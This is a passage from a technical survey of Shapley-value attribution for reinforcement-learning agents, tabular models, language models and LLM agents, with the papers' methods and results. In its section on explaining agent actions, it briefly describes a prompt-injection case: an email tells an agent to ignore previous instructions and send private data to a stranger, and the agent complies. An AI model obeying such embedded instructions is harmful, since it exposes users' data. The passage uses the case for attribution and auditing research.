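The outcome game uses the expected return, which averages over chance events, so it can't show whether a particular good result came from the agent's choices or from luck. Li, Lee and Bareinboim address this question in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) by dividing credit among the agent's actions instead of its features. They take a recorded episode, replace some of its actions with choices from a baseline policy, and keep the original chance events wherever the state and action are unchanged. The payoff is the difference between the actual return and the return of the altered episode. In their test, the first action leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to a branch where a coin flip does. Their method correctly gives the last action no credit on the coin-flip branch. The credit still depends on the baseline policy. In a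 13-step task where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, a random baseline spreads the credit almost evenly over the steps. If the baseline can find its way but ignores walls, fetching the key and opening the door get a substantial share of the credit, and the steps after the door get almost none.

### Larger tasks

Exact scores are practical only for small problems, because the payoff of every subset of features is an average over all states. Outcome scores take the most computation, because each combination of a state and a subset defines a different policy whose return has to be estimated. For all the states of the small Minesweeper game, that would be over 11 billion policies.

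In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate the scores for all states at once. The first network takes a state with some features masked as input and is trained to predict the original policy's action probabilities. Many states look the same once masked, so the network's best prediction is the average of the policy's action probabilities across those states, which is the payoff in the behaviour game.

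To explain outcomes, a second network estimates the return of an agent that uses these predictions in the state being explained and its original policy in all other states. A final network learns to output the scores of all the features, using the same weighted least squares as Kernel SHAP. If the scores don't sum to the correct total, the method divides the difference equally among the features.

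Beechey and Şimşek could compare the estimates with exact values on a version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour payoffs, the outcome payoffs and the outcome scores. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.1, which is small enough to identify the main features but perhaps not to rank similar ones. Errors in the earlier networks also carried over into the later ones.

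They then estimated behaviour scores for versions with 24, 30 and 36 features. The largest version has at least 280 billion states. The first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the final one needed 0.7 to 0.8 million. Neither number clearly increased as the game grew. In a separate test on grids of different sizes, the number of updates grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features.

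These results show that training remains feasible, but not that the scores are accurate. Exact values can't feasibly be computed for the larger games, and a low error in the final network shows only that it agrees with the first network. Beechey and Şimşek point this out. In one position of the largest game, the recent guesses got most of the credit and the unused rows got almost none, which is reasonable but only one example. Beechey and Şimşek didn't record how much computing time the experiments took.

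One variant omits the first network to reduce training. Whenever a payoff is needed, it uses the policy's action probability in one randomly chosen state that matches the known features. A single draw is noisy, but the noise averages out over many updates. In the small game, this variant roughly halved the total training and was as accurate as using exact payoffs. It requires a way to draw matching states, which is harder when states rarely repeat.

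Beechey and Şimşek also updated the explanations while the agent was still learning. The errors rose sharply whenever the agent's policy improved quickly if the explanation networks got only one or two updates for each update to the agent, but stayed fairly low with ten or fifty.

### SHAP scores and the performance of trained agents

Most researchers who apply Shapley values to agents use the standard SHAP software on the policy. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues tested whether the features that SHAP ranks as important for an agent's actions are also important for its return. They trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft and to move five kinds of simulated robot forward as fast as possible. The features include joint angles and speeds, and the actions are engine thrusts or joint torques.

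For each agent, they used Kernel SHAP to attribute the actions in 1,000 states. A feature's importance was its average absolute SHAP value across these states and all parts of the action, adjusted for how much each part normally varies. They then fixed one feature at a time at its average value and ran the agent for 100 episodes. If importance for actions matches importance for performance, fixing more important features should lead to lower returns, giving a strong negative correlation between importance and return.

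| Task | Features | Parts of each action | Correlation between importance and return | Variation in return explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 | −0.83 | 69% |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | −0.91 | 83% |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | −0.04 | 0.1% |
| Walker | 17 | 6 | −0.69 | 47% |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6 | −0.53 | 28% |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | −0.56 | 31% |

Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that SHAP is valuable but should be used with caution. The correlations between importance and return are strong for the two simplest tasks, although eight features are too few for a precise estimate. For the walker, half-cheetah and ant, importance explains less than half of the variation in return, and some features with low importance were essential.

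For the hopper, a one-legged robot, a feature's importance is no guide to performance, because holding any single feature fixed makes the return collapse. Engelhardt and colleagues then trained new hoppers, each without access to one feature. Most reached returns of around 3,000 or more, compared with about 3,660 for the original. So for most features, the original agent failed without the feature, but an agent trained without it could do the task fairly well. A method that explains one trained agent can't reveal this difference.

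In videos of the episodes where holding a feature fixed ruined performance even though SHAP had rated it unimportant, the robot typically fell over or left the safe range in which the episode could continue. Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that SHAP may not handle interactions between features. Shapley values do include interactions, so it is more likely that the scores measure how much a feature changes the action, not how much that change affects the return. A small change in torque can topple a hopper, while a swimmer can't fall. Gridworld-C shows that credit for actions and credit for the return can disagree even when both are exact.

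Fixing one feature at a time can also miss features that matter when others can stand in for them. Engelhardt and colleagues found that the agent could often cope without any one of several features but failed completely when it lacked them all, much as in the "1 OR 1" case. Average returns can also hide two very different results. Without the angle of its front tip, the swimmer has to guess which side the tip is on. It does well if it guesses right and stops moving if it guesses wrong.

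They also warn against reading a sudden change in a feature's score during an episode as a change in its importance. One of the swimmer's speeds has a large positive score for the front rotor's torque, then a large negative one a few steps later. The torque has reversed direction, and the speed contributes strongly to it both times.

Their results cover only scores for actions. They considered applying Shapley values to the return, which would match their performance test more closely, but left this for later work because it takes more computation.

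## Tests on models whose dependence is known

Engelhardt and colleagues could measure how much an agent's return fell when they fixed a feature, but they didn't know in advance which features its network depended on. Testing whether attributions are faithful to a model requires independent evidence of what the model depends on. Researchers get this evidence by deleting features, retraining the model without them, measuring the effects of interventions, or building a known dependence into the model.

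Scores can do badly in such a test because the software estimated them poorly, or because exact Shapley scores measure something different from what the test measures. More computation would help only in the first case. For example, the exact Shapley scores for x1 OR x2 at (1,1), with a reference input of (0,0), are 1/2 each. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so a test that removes one feature at a time would count both scores as wrong.

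### Deleting features

The simplest test is to replace the highest-scoring features with a neutral value, such as zero or the average, and measure how quickly the output or the accuracy falls. A steep fall supports the ranking. This test works on any trained model, even when nobody knows which features the model depends on.

But it fails for OR functions like the one above, as Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*

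Deletion, like the marginal version, can create inputs unlike any in the training data, a problem discussed in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The choice of replacement also favours attribution methods that remove features in the same way. When Chen and colleagues set loan applicants' features to their average values, marginal scores did best almost by definition. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) suggests treating deletion tests as attribution methods in their own right. A good result therefore shows that a ranking predicts the effects of one kind of replacement, which is useful only if that replacement matters to the user.

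### Retraining without the features

The ROAR test (remove and retrain) avoids giving a model inputs unlike those it was trained on. It replaces the top-ranked features with their averages in both the training and the test data, then trains a new model on the altered training data and measures its accuracy on the altered test data.

But the scores describe the original model, not the retrained one. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the original model uses only x1, although x2 would do equally well. A model retrained without x1 switches to x2 and loses no accuracy, so the test rejects a correct attribution to x1. Retraining shows whether the data contain a substitute for a feature, which matters to someone choosing what to measure but not to someone auditing a particular model.

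The test may also fail to distinguish between methods. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) applied it to SHAP and four other methods on data about income and credit card default, removing up to half of the features. On the income data, average accuracy, calculated from the areas under the accuracy curves, was between 78.8% and 80.1%, compared with 81.5% when nothing was removed. Accuracy fell only slightly whichever method ranked the features, so the test could show little about which ranking was better.

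### Interventions that the model was trained to handle

Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the measured effects of the interventions to within the tolerance.
- Validity: the model was trained on the altered inputs, or its training explicitly prepared it for them.

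The definition is useful because it requires people to specify which interventions they mean. In the OR example, the two scores of 1/2 add up to 1, the effect of removing both features, but removing only one has an effect of 0. The scores are therefore faithful for removing both features, but for removing one only if the tolerance is at least 1/2.

Removal tests are valid on models trained to cope with missing features, but most existing models weren't trained this way. Such training also affects what a removal measures, because the model learns to make its best guess from the remaining features. Removing a feature then shows how much information is lost with it, which is closer to the conditional Shapley value than to the marginal one.

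Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) follow a similar principle in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. In one test, they trained a network to recognise silhouettes of artificial birds. Their data set builds on one whose training images include birds with parts missing. They took a part's true importance to be the fall in the network's output when that part is removed. They then measured the overlap between true and estimated importance on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. KernelSHAP scored 0.34, and no method scored above 0.38.

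One test on tabular data shows how much the results depend on the intervention. Each of three features takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and a feature's true importance is the fall in the model's output when that feature drops by one step.

| Method | Overlap with measured effects |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.56 |

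The effect of a step as small as 0.01 is almost proportional to the slope, so the gradient was bound to do well. KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all compared the input with zero and got similar results. Sampling is unlikely to explain much of KernelSHAP's error here, because it drew 25 samples and three features have only six subsets besides the empty and full ones. Most of the gap comes from using the effect of a tiny change to test attributions that compare the input with zero.

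### Planting a dependence

Researchers can also arrange the data so that an accurate model has to use certain features. In an early example from 2021, Zhou and colleagues used photographs of similar bird species. They assigned the labels by coin flip, so the birds' appearance did not predict the label, and then altered only the images with a positive label, for example by blurring them or adding a watermark. A network could do better than chance only by detecting the alteration.

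They trained 100 networks, and 70% of them reached an accuracy above 95%. For these networks, nearly all the credit should fall on the region that the alteration can affect. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, but on average it put only 69% of the credit there. The regions covered 40% of the image, so scattering the credit at random would have put 40% there. Some of the other 31%, though probably not all, may be legitimate, because pixels elsewhere can change a network's confidence without changing its answer.

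The methods also tended to detect a watermark's presence better than its absence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. SHAP scores for a language model's internal features identified the effects of inserted text fairly well but did little better than chance for removed text.

Katakam planted dependence in tables with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the label. The rest were pure noise. A neural network learned each task, and SHAP explained its correct predictions using 200 background rows. The table gives the share of credit that went to noise features:

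| Task | If credit were spread evenly | LIME | SHAP | AGOP-IxG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75% | 17% | 16% | 7% |
| Sparse, nonlinear | 75% | 62% | 41% | 24% |
| Interactions | 70% | 63% | 50% | 40% |

These figures may overstate SHAP's errors, because the right answers come from the rule that generated the labels, not from the network. Some labels were deliberately wrong, and on the two nonlinear tasks the network fitted its training data perfectly but got about 15% of new cases wrong. It had memorised the wrong labels, and may well have used the noise features to do so. If so, some of the credit SHAP gives those features is correct. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, filters out directions in which the network's gradients are usually weak, so it could hide a real dependence on noise. Changing the noise features and rerunning the network would show how much it used them.

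Building the network by hand removes this doubt. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) made small networks that each carry out one known operation, along with trained copies. In one test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't change the predicted probabilities, just as the customer's bonus couldn't change the delivery robot's choice of road. KernelSHAP and a method that samples orders of the features both gave these features almost no credit, in both the hand-built and the trained networks.

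Even with a hand-built network, someone has to decide what the right scores are. In another of Lee and colleagues' tests, a switch determines the weight of a second feature, x. Suppose the output is x when the switch is 0 and 3x when it is 1, and the baseline is zero. If both inputs are 1, the output is 3. The expected scores in this test match each feature's value times its slope, which gives 3 for x and 0 for the switch. The exact Shapley scores are 2 for x and 1 for the switch, because turning on the switch raises the output by 2 if x is already 1. Both pairs of scores add up to 3, and more sampling would not remove the difference between them.

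Tests with planted features are therefore best at exposing failures. If a method misses a feature that a network must be using, it can't be trusted to find unknown ones. Passing is weaker evidence that a method works, since an ordinary model may combine its features in ways the tests don't cover. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a real model, researchers train one that must use a known feature and check that the method finds it.

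### Suppressor variables

A model can need a feature that carries no information about the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model predicts better if it uses age to correct the reading. Age is a suppressor variable, which helps by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

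The simplest case, in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), has two features, x1 = s + d and x2 = d, where s is the signal to be predicted and d is an unrelated disturbance. The model x1 − x2 recovers s exactly, although x2 alone contains no information about s.

Suppose s is −1 or 1 and d is −2, 0 or 2, all equally likely and independent. When the signal is 1, the model always outputs 1, but the scores vary with the disturbance:

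| d | x1 | x2 | Marginal score of x1 | Marginal score of x2 | Conditional score of x1 | Conditional score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the marginal version gives all the positive credit to the suppressor, x2, and a negative score to x1, the only feature that contains the signal. In the conditional version, x2 gets no credit when it is added first, because it is uninformative alone. It gets credit when it is added second, unless x1 already determines the answer, as it does when x1 is 3.

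Wilming and colleagues derived exact formulas for a similar problem with normally distributed noise. When the noise in the two features is correlated, both versions generally give the suppressor a nonzero score. The suppressor's weight in the model can be more than twice that of the informative feature, so ignoring small scores wouldn't help. They found that the suppressor does score zero if the payoff is each feature's weight times its correlation with the target. The suppressor's correlation with the target is zero, so this payoff leaves out the help it gives to the other feature.

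Whether it is an error to credit a suppressor depends on what the score is meant to show. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the target. If age is a suppressor and a clerk mistypes a patient's age, the prediction will be wrong, so a score showing that the model uses age is correct and useful. But it would be a mistake to conclude from that score that age is related to the disease.

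Haufe and colleagues want a stricter standard, under which a feature may get credit only if it is statistically associated with the target. They argue that checking models, making discoveries and choosing interventions all require this. The standard seems necessary, though not sufficient, for discoveries and for interventions meant to change the real outcome. It is too strict for debugging, as the mistyped age shows. Their point about protected attributes is more persuasive. A model may use sex only to remove sex-related variation from another feature, so an auditor who sees a nonzero score for sex still has to find out how the model uses that feature.

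Suppressors also affect the tests of attribution methods. In the example, the best linear model explains all of the variation in the signal with x2, but only 27% without it. A method that gives x2 credit therefore scores better on deletion and retraining tests, but worse on a test based on association with the target. Haufe and colleagues conclude that deletion and retraining tests share the limitations of the methods they are meant to judge.

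### Estimates compared with exact scores

Estimation error is easier to test because the exact Shapley score is the right answer by definition. Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP with exact scores for decision trees trained on six data sets with six to ten two-valued features. The exact calculation treats all inputs as equally likely, so they drew SHAP's background data uniformly from the same inputs. Because both calculations used the same distribution, any disagreement comes from estimation.

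SHAP never reproduced the exact scores, so they compared the order of the features instead. For each prediction, they counted the pairs of features that SHAP put in the wrong order:

| Wrong pairs | Share of the 3,200 predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| At most 2 | 15.4% |
| At most 4 | 29.4% |
| At most 8 | 70.4% |
| At most 12 | 94.8% |

They conclude that SHAP is flawed even as a way to estimate Shapley values. The results are poor for such small models, but a perfect order is a strict standard. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a random order would get 22.5 of them wrong on average. On the two data sets with ten features, SHAP never got more than 16 wrong. Ties may also have inflated the error counts, because features with interchangeable roles have equal exact scores, and even a slight error in the estimates ranks one above another.

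The calculation first estimates the payoff of each subset and then combines the payoffs into scores, as Jullum and colleagues explain. Either step can go wrong on its own.

Using too few subsets causes errors in the second step. On hand-built networks that compute AND and OR of ten features, Lee and colleagues found a mean squared error of about 0.35 for KernelSHAP and 0.01 for sampling feature orders. They suggest that KernelSHAP is less accurate because it fits a linear function to a nonlinear model, but that can't be the whole explanation, since its weighted regression gives exact Shapley values for any model when it includes every subset. When it includes only some of the 1,024 subsets, the result for a nonlinear model depends on which ones it draws. On a linear network, where a few subsets are enough, neither method had measurable error.

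The problem grows with the number of features. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the outlines of their birds into series of up to 1,251 points and explained a classifier of these series. KernelSHAP treated every point as a feature, and its overlap with the measured effects was only 0.007. They suspect that their small background contributed to the low overlap. But T-SHAP, a variant that scores windows of consecutive points, reached 0.42 with the same kind of background, so the number of features is a more likely cause. T-SHAP was still no better than chance at ranking important points above unimportant ones.

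A small background causes errors in the first step, and adding more subsets doesn't reduce them. For example, a linear model might have weights of 1 and 0.9 on two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (1,1), the exact marginal scores are 0.50 and 0.45. In a random background of 100 rows, each feature's average is typically off by about 0.05, as much as the gap between the scores, and the features are ranked in the wrong order about 23% of the time. With 10,000 rows, the typical error falls to 0.005, and a wrong ranking is extremely unlikely.

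Replacing the background with a few typical inputs saves time but can change the scores. Suppose a model returns x² and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average output is 1/3, so the exact score for an input of 1 is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. If the background is the single average input, 0, the exact score is 1, because the baseline output is now 0.

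## Shapley scores for language models and their agents

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Computing Shapley scores for such a model requires choosing which parts of the text are the players, how to remove a part, and which number to use as the payoff.

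Tokens are the smallest possible players, but a prompt with 1,000 tokens has 2^1000 subsets. Researchers therefore often use larger units, such as sentences, retrieved documents or an agent's tools.

### One prompt, four payoffs

Suppose a shop's automated assistant receives a prompt with three sentences:

- Rule: "Refund any parcel that is more than two days late."
- Delay: "This customer's parcel is three days late."
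- Language: "Write to the customer in French."

The assistant issues a refund and sends a message that begins with "Bonjour". Suppose it issues a refund only if the prompt contains both the rule and the delay, and writes in French only if the prompt tells it to. Suppose also that writing in French accounts for 0.6 of a message's similarity to the original, and mentioning the refund accounts for the other 0.4. The customer reads only French, so she is satisfied only if she gets a refund and a message in French.

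| Payoff | Rule | Delay | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the message begins with "Bonjour" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Similarity to the original message | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Whether the assistant issues a refund | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Whether the customer is satisfied | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

All four rows are correct Shapley values for the same prompt and assistant. But someone who used the similarity payoff to investigate the refund would give most of the credit to the instruction to write in French, which had no effect on the refund.

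The scores also depend on the choice of players. If the prompt gave the delay in two sentences, "The parcel was due on Monday" and "Today is Thursday", the refund would depend on three sentences instead of two. The rule's score would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, although the rule would be just as necessary.

### Deleting, masking and replacing text

The simplest way to remove text is to delete it. *TokenSHAP* (2024) deletes tokens from a prompt and measures how similar the new answer is to the original one. A token's score is the average similarity with the token present minus the average with it absent. When computed over all subsets of tokens, this difference is the Banzhaf value, which weights every subset equally, rather than the Shapley value. Deletion can also make a sentence ungrammatical or reverse its meaning, as when "not guilty" becomes "guilty".

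Another option is to replace each removed token with a mask, a special token that stands for missing text. Most language models are trained on text without masks. Madsen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct text in which masks hide some of the tokens, so a masked prompt is a normal input for it. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But their attribution method masks only one token at a time, so unlike Shapley values computed with the same mask, it can miss a fact that the prompt gives twice.

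Replacing a phrase with a neutral one keeps the text readable. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) defends this approach for financial text, using Shapley values with a single reference input. It explains the output of FinBERT, a model that classifies financial text as positive, neutral or negative. The score being explained is the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative". A sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter scores 0.94, and a neutral reference sentence about a financial statement scores −0.04. The Shapley values assign 0.95 of the 0.98 difference to "strong", 0.05 to "earnings" and −0.02 to the phrase about the quarter.

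Chen and Guo prove that a phrase's score can't be negative if the phrase never gives a lower output than its replacement, whatever the rest of the text. The score is an average of the differences between the two outputs, and none of those differences is negative. The theorem is reassuring about the scores, but it doesn't show that the model understands finance, and its condition can fail. For example, "strong" is good news before "earnings" but perhaps not before "headwinds". "Strong" would also probably get a much larger score if its replacement were "weak" rather than no adjective.

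Replacement works well when a prompt contains numbers. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) treats pieces of price information in a survey prompt as players and the model's numerical answer as the payoff. To remove the information about energy prices, for example, it substitutes their average value, so the prompt is still an ordinary survey question.

### Random answers and repeated runs

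Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Completeness can therefore fail if the model runs separately for each player's score. With two players, a and b, half the payoff of a alone is added to a's score and half is subtracted from b's. If that payoff is 0.6 when calculating a's score and 0.8 when calculating b's, the two scores add up to 0.1 less than they should.

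Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, show that storing and reusing the answer for each subset restores completeness. It also saves many runs. But each stored answer is still a single random draw, so the scores can add up correctly and still be inaccurate. Averaging several answers for each subset would reduce the error but require more runs. They also test a method that takes less computation because it varies only a few neighbouring parts of the prompt at a time, but it loses completeness and symmetry.

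The amount of computation also limits how many retrieved documents researchers can use as players. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) gives each document a score for each token of an answer, which is feasible only for a few documents. The calculation assumes that the documents are independent, although documents retrieved for the same question often overlap.

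*TokenShapley* (2025) reduces the computation needed by explaining a simpler predictor. It stores a numerical summary of the text before each token in the context, together with that token. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the most similar stored summaries and computes Shapley values for a predictor based on them. The scores describe the language model only to the extent that the simpler predictor behaves like it.

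### Influence through generated text

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a sentence in the prompt can influence the answer through the model's earlier steps. Suppose a prompt reads: "Ana has 3 boxes. Each box holds 4 pens. She gives away 2 pens. How many are left?" The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". Suppose also that 80% of the direct influence on the second line comes from the first line and 20% from the sentence about giving pens away, and that the first line depends equally on the prompt's first two sentences.

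If we ignore the generated line, all the credit goes to the sentence about giving pens away. If we trace the first line's influence back to the prompt, the three sentences get 40%, 40% and 20%.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, turn this idea into a method called CAGE. They use an existing attribution method to measure how much each generated token or sentence depends on everything before it. They set negative influences to zero and scale the rest to add up to 1. If A is the table of direct influences, the total influence is

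A + A² + A³ + …,

where A² counts influence through one intermediate step, A³ through two, and so on. Because CAGE drops negative influences, it can't show that a sentence worked against the answer.

They tested CAGE with five attribution methods and four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and measured what fraction of the relevant sentences got close to an equal share of the credit. CAGE raised this fraction in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With a method that replaces one sentence at a time, the fraction rose from 0.24 to 0.42 on the smallest model. The measure assumes that relevant sentences deserve equal credit, which won't always be true. CAGE also did better in every deletion test they report, by an average of 16% on the maths problems and 11% on the other two data sets.

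None of the five methods uses Shapley values. A Shapley calculation includes indirect influence without CAGE if the model writes a new answer for each subset of the prompt. If the calculation keeps the generated steps and only recalculates the probability of the final answer, it misses most of this influence. For example, once "3 × 4 = 12" is written, the model can get 10 with little use of the first two sentences.

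### Features inside the model

Researchers can also apply Shapley values to a language model's internal activity. At each layer, this activity is a long list of numbers, few of which have a clear meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Many of these features seem to correspond to recognisable ideas.

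*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tests whether SHAP can identify which of these internal features matter. The test uses GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a dictionary of 32,768 features. The researchers trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. One was linear and the other was a neural network. They computed SHAP scores for the probes' predictions and averaged them over 2,000 reviews.

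They then measured what the features did in GPT-2. They increased the activity of 116 features one at a time, a technique called steering, and recorded how much this shifted GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The table shows how well each ranking of the features matched the size and the direction of these shifts:

| Ranking | Correlation with size | Correlation with direction |
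|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |

Only the two SHAP correlations with size and the weights' correlation with direction are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. SHAP therefore gave some indication of how much a feature mattered, but not of which way it pushed the model.

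Averaging probably caused the failure on direction. In a linear model such as this probe, a feature's score is its weight times its deviation from the background average. The researchers drew the 100 background reviews from the same collection as the 2,000 reviews they explained. A feature's average in the two samples therefore differs only by chance, and its averaged score is its weight times a small random number that is as likely to be negative as positive. The weights alone predicted direction fairly well.

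Scores for single reviews avoid this problem. In a test on 100 reviews, the researchers switched off one active feature at a time. The scores' correlations with direction were 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network, higher than for the averaged scores but still low. One possible reason is that SHAP explained the probes, while the interventions measured GPT-2 itself, and a probe can use a feature differently from GPT-2.

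The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, SHAP did so 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another likely reason is that a feature switched off by the deletion has a value of zero, so its score is small if its average is also close to zero.

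SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed much more closely with one another than with the measured effects. On the neural network probe, their rankings had pairwise correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

### What models say about their own predictions

Asking a language model which features it uses would take much less computation than calculating Shapley scores. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) compared such answers with SHAP scores. Four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring financial licences from the names and values of 15 to 21 features.

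For each numerical feature, the researchers asked the model whether its impact on the task would be positive, neutral or negative. They compared the answer with the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP scores over 250 predictions, counting correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral. Agreement averaged between 25% and 57%, depending on the model and on whether the prompt also asked for a reason. Random answers would agree 33% of the time. For the feature that mattered most to Qwen-2.5-7B's bankruptcy predictions, the model's answer was "positive", although the feature's SHAP scores fell as its value rose.

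AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the models can't identify a feature's impact on classification. The evidence is limited because the question was ambiguous. It gave only a feature's name and was about the task, not the model's own predictions. A "positive" impact could also mean that the feature is useful, not that it raises the predicted probability. Some of the disagreement between the models' answers and the SHAP scores may also come from errors in the scores, which used only five background points and four orders of the features. Changing a feature's value in the prompt and rerunning the model would test both the answers and the scores.

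### Which tools affected an agent's answer

A language-model agent can call tools, such as a calculator or a booking system, and use their output to decide what to do next. As with other agents, an explanation can be about a score, the action the agent takes or the result it achieves.

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide a similarity score among an agent's tools. The score measures how similar the agent's answer with a subset of the tools is to its answer with all of them. With eight tools, the method runs the agent on about 130 of the 256 subsets. In one test, Horovicz gave an agent based on GPT-4o-mini three useful tools and four irrelevant ones, such as an alarm and a music player. The tool that each question called for had an average Shapley score of 0.53, compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant tools, and it ranked first for six of seven questions.

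Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity by 0.67 on average, and removing the lowest-scoring one lowered it by 0.05. These drops measure only how much the answer changed, though Horovicz describes them as a loss of quality. If a faulty calculator gave a wrong result that the agent repeated, the calculator would still get a high score. The removal test also uses the same similarity measure as the scores, so it doesn't validate them independently.

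### Why an agent took an action

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, explain an agent's action by scoring the items in its history, such as user messages, memories and tool outputs. They start with the first item and add the others in the order they occurred. Each item's score is the change it causes in the log-probability of the action. Within the highest-scoring items, they then score each sentence by how much the action depends on it and how well it supports the action by itself.

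In one case, a user asks an agent to read an email. The email contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and send private data to a stranger, and the agent obeys. The method gives the highest score to the email and, within it, to the malicious instruction.

These aren't Shapley scores, because the items are added in only one order. This keeps every partial history realistic, but if either of two items would trigger the action on its own, the earlier one gets nearly all the credit.

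To check the sentence scores, Qian and colleagues had five people mark the sentences that had probably led to the action in each of eight constructed cases. They counted only the sentences that all five had marked. The top-ranked sentence was one of these 94% of the time, compared with 81% for a method that removes one sentence at a time. This shows that people find the explanations plausible, but people can't observe what the model used.

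A single action can also have several explanations. If an agent cancels a flight, the decision to cancel may come from the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from her first message. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* therefore starts with a specific question, such as which policy justified the action or where a number came from. Its benchmark has 1,396 such questions with human-checked answers. On a test set of 1,041 questions, a system based on small open models found the right source for 64.5%, compared with 60.4% for the best large commercial model.

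These answers identify where the basis for an action appears in the record, which the researchers distinguish from what caused the action inside the agent's model. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) offers a similar benchmark for longer tasks, covering instructions, tool outputs and memories.

### What contributed to an agent's results

Three studies use Shapley values to credit parts of an agent's design or instructions for its performance over a set of test tasks. None attributes the result of a single run to particular sentences or documents in that run's input.

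*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) divides credit for task success among an agent's modules for planning, reasoning, acting and reflection. On algebra problems, the scores for planning, reasoning and acting correlated with another language model's ratings of those abilities at 0.81, 0.77 and 0.67, respectively. These correlations show that the two assessments agree, but not that changing a module would have the effect its score predicts.

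In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide credit for an agent's success among the steps of its written instructions. The instructions for their three tasks (writing offer letters, scheduling factory work and parsing dialogue) had 9 to 11 steps. They ran the agent with every subset of steps, up to 2,048 per task, and measured its success on three test cases. Success fell faster when they removed steps in order of Shapley score, highest first, than when they followed any other ranking they tried.

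This test was not independent of the scores, because it reused the runs from which they were computed. The success rate after a removal was the average over all the subsets without the removed steps. With one step removed, this average is below the overall average by exactly half the step's Banzhaf value. Banzhaf and Shapley values are usually similar, so the Shapley ranking was likely to do well. Measuring the effect of removals on new test cases would be a better check.

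Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B. The payoff was accuracy on 100 questions. Liu scored answers to HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several texts, by word overlap with the right answer, and answers to GSM8K maths problems by whether they were exactly right.

| Addition | Score on HotpotQA | Score on GSM8K |
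|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
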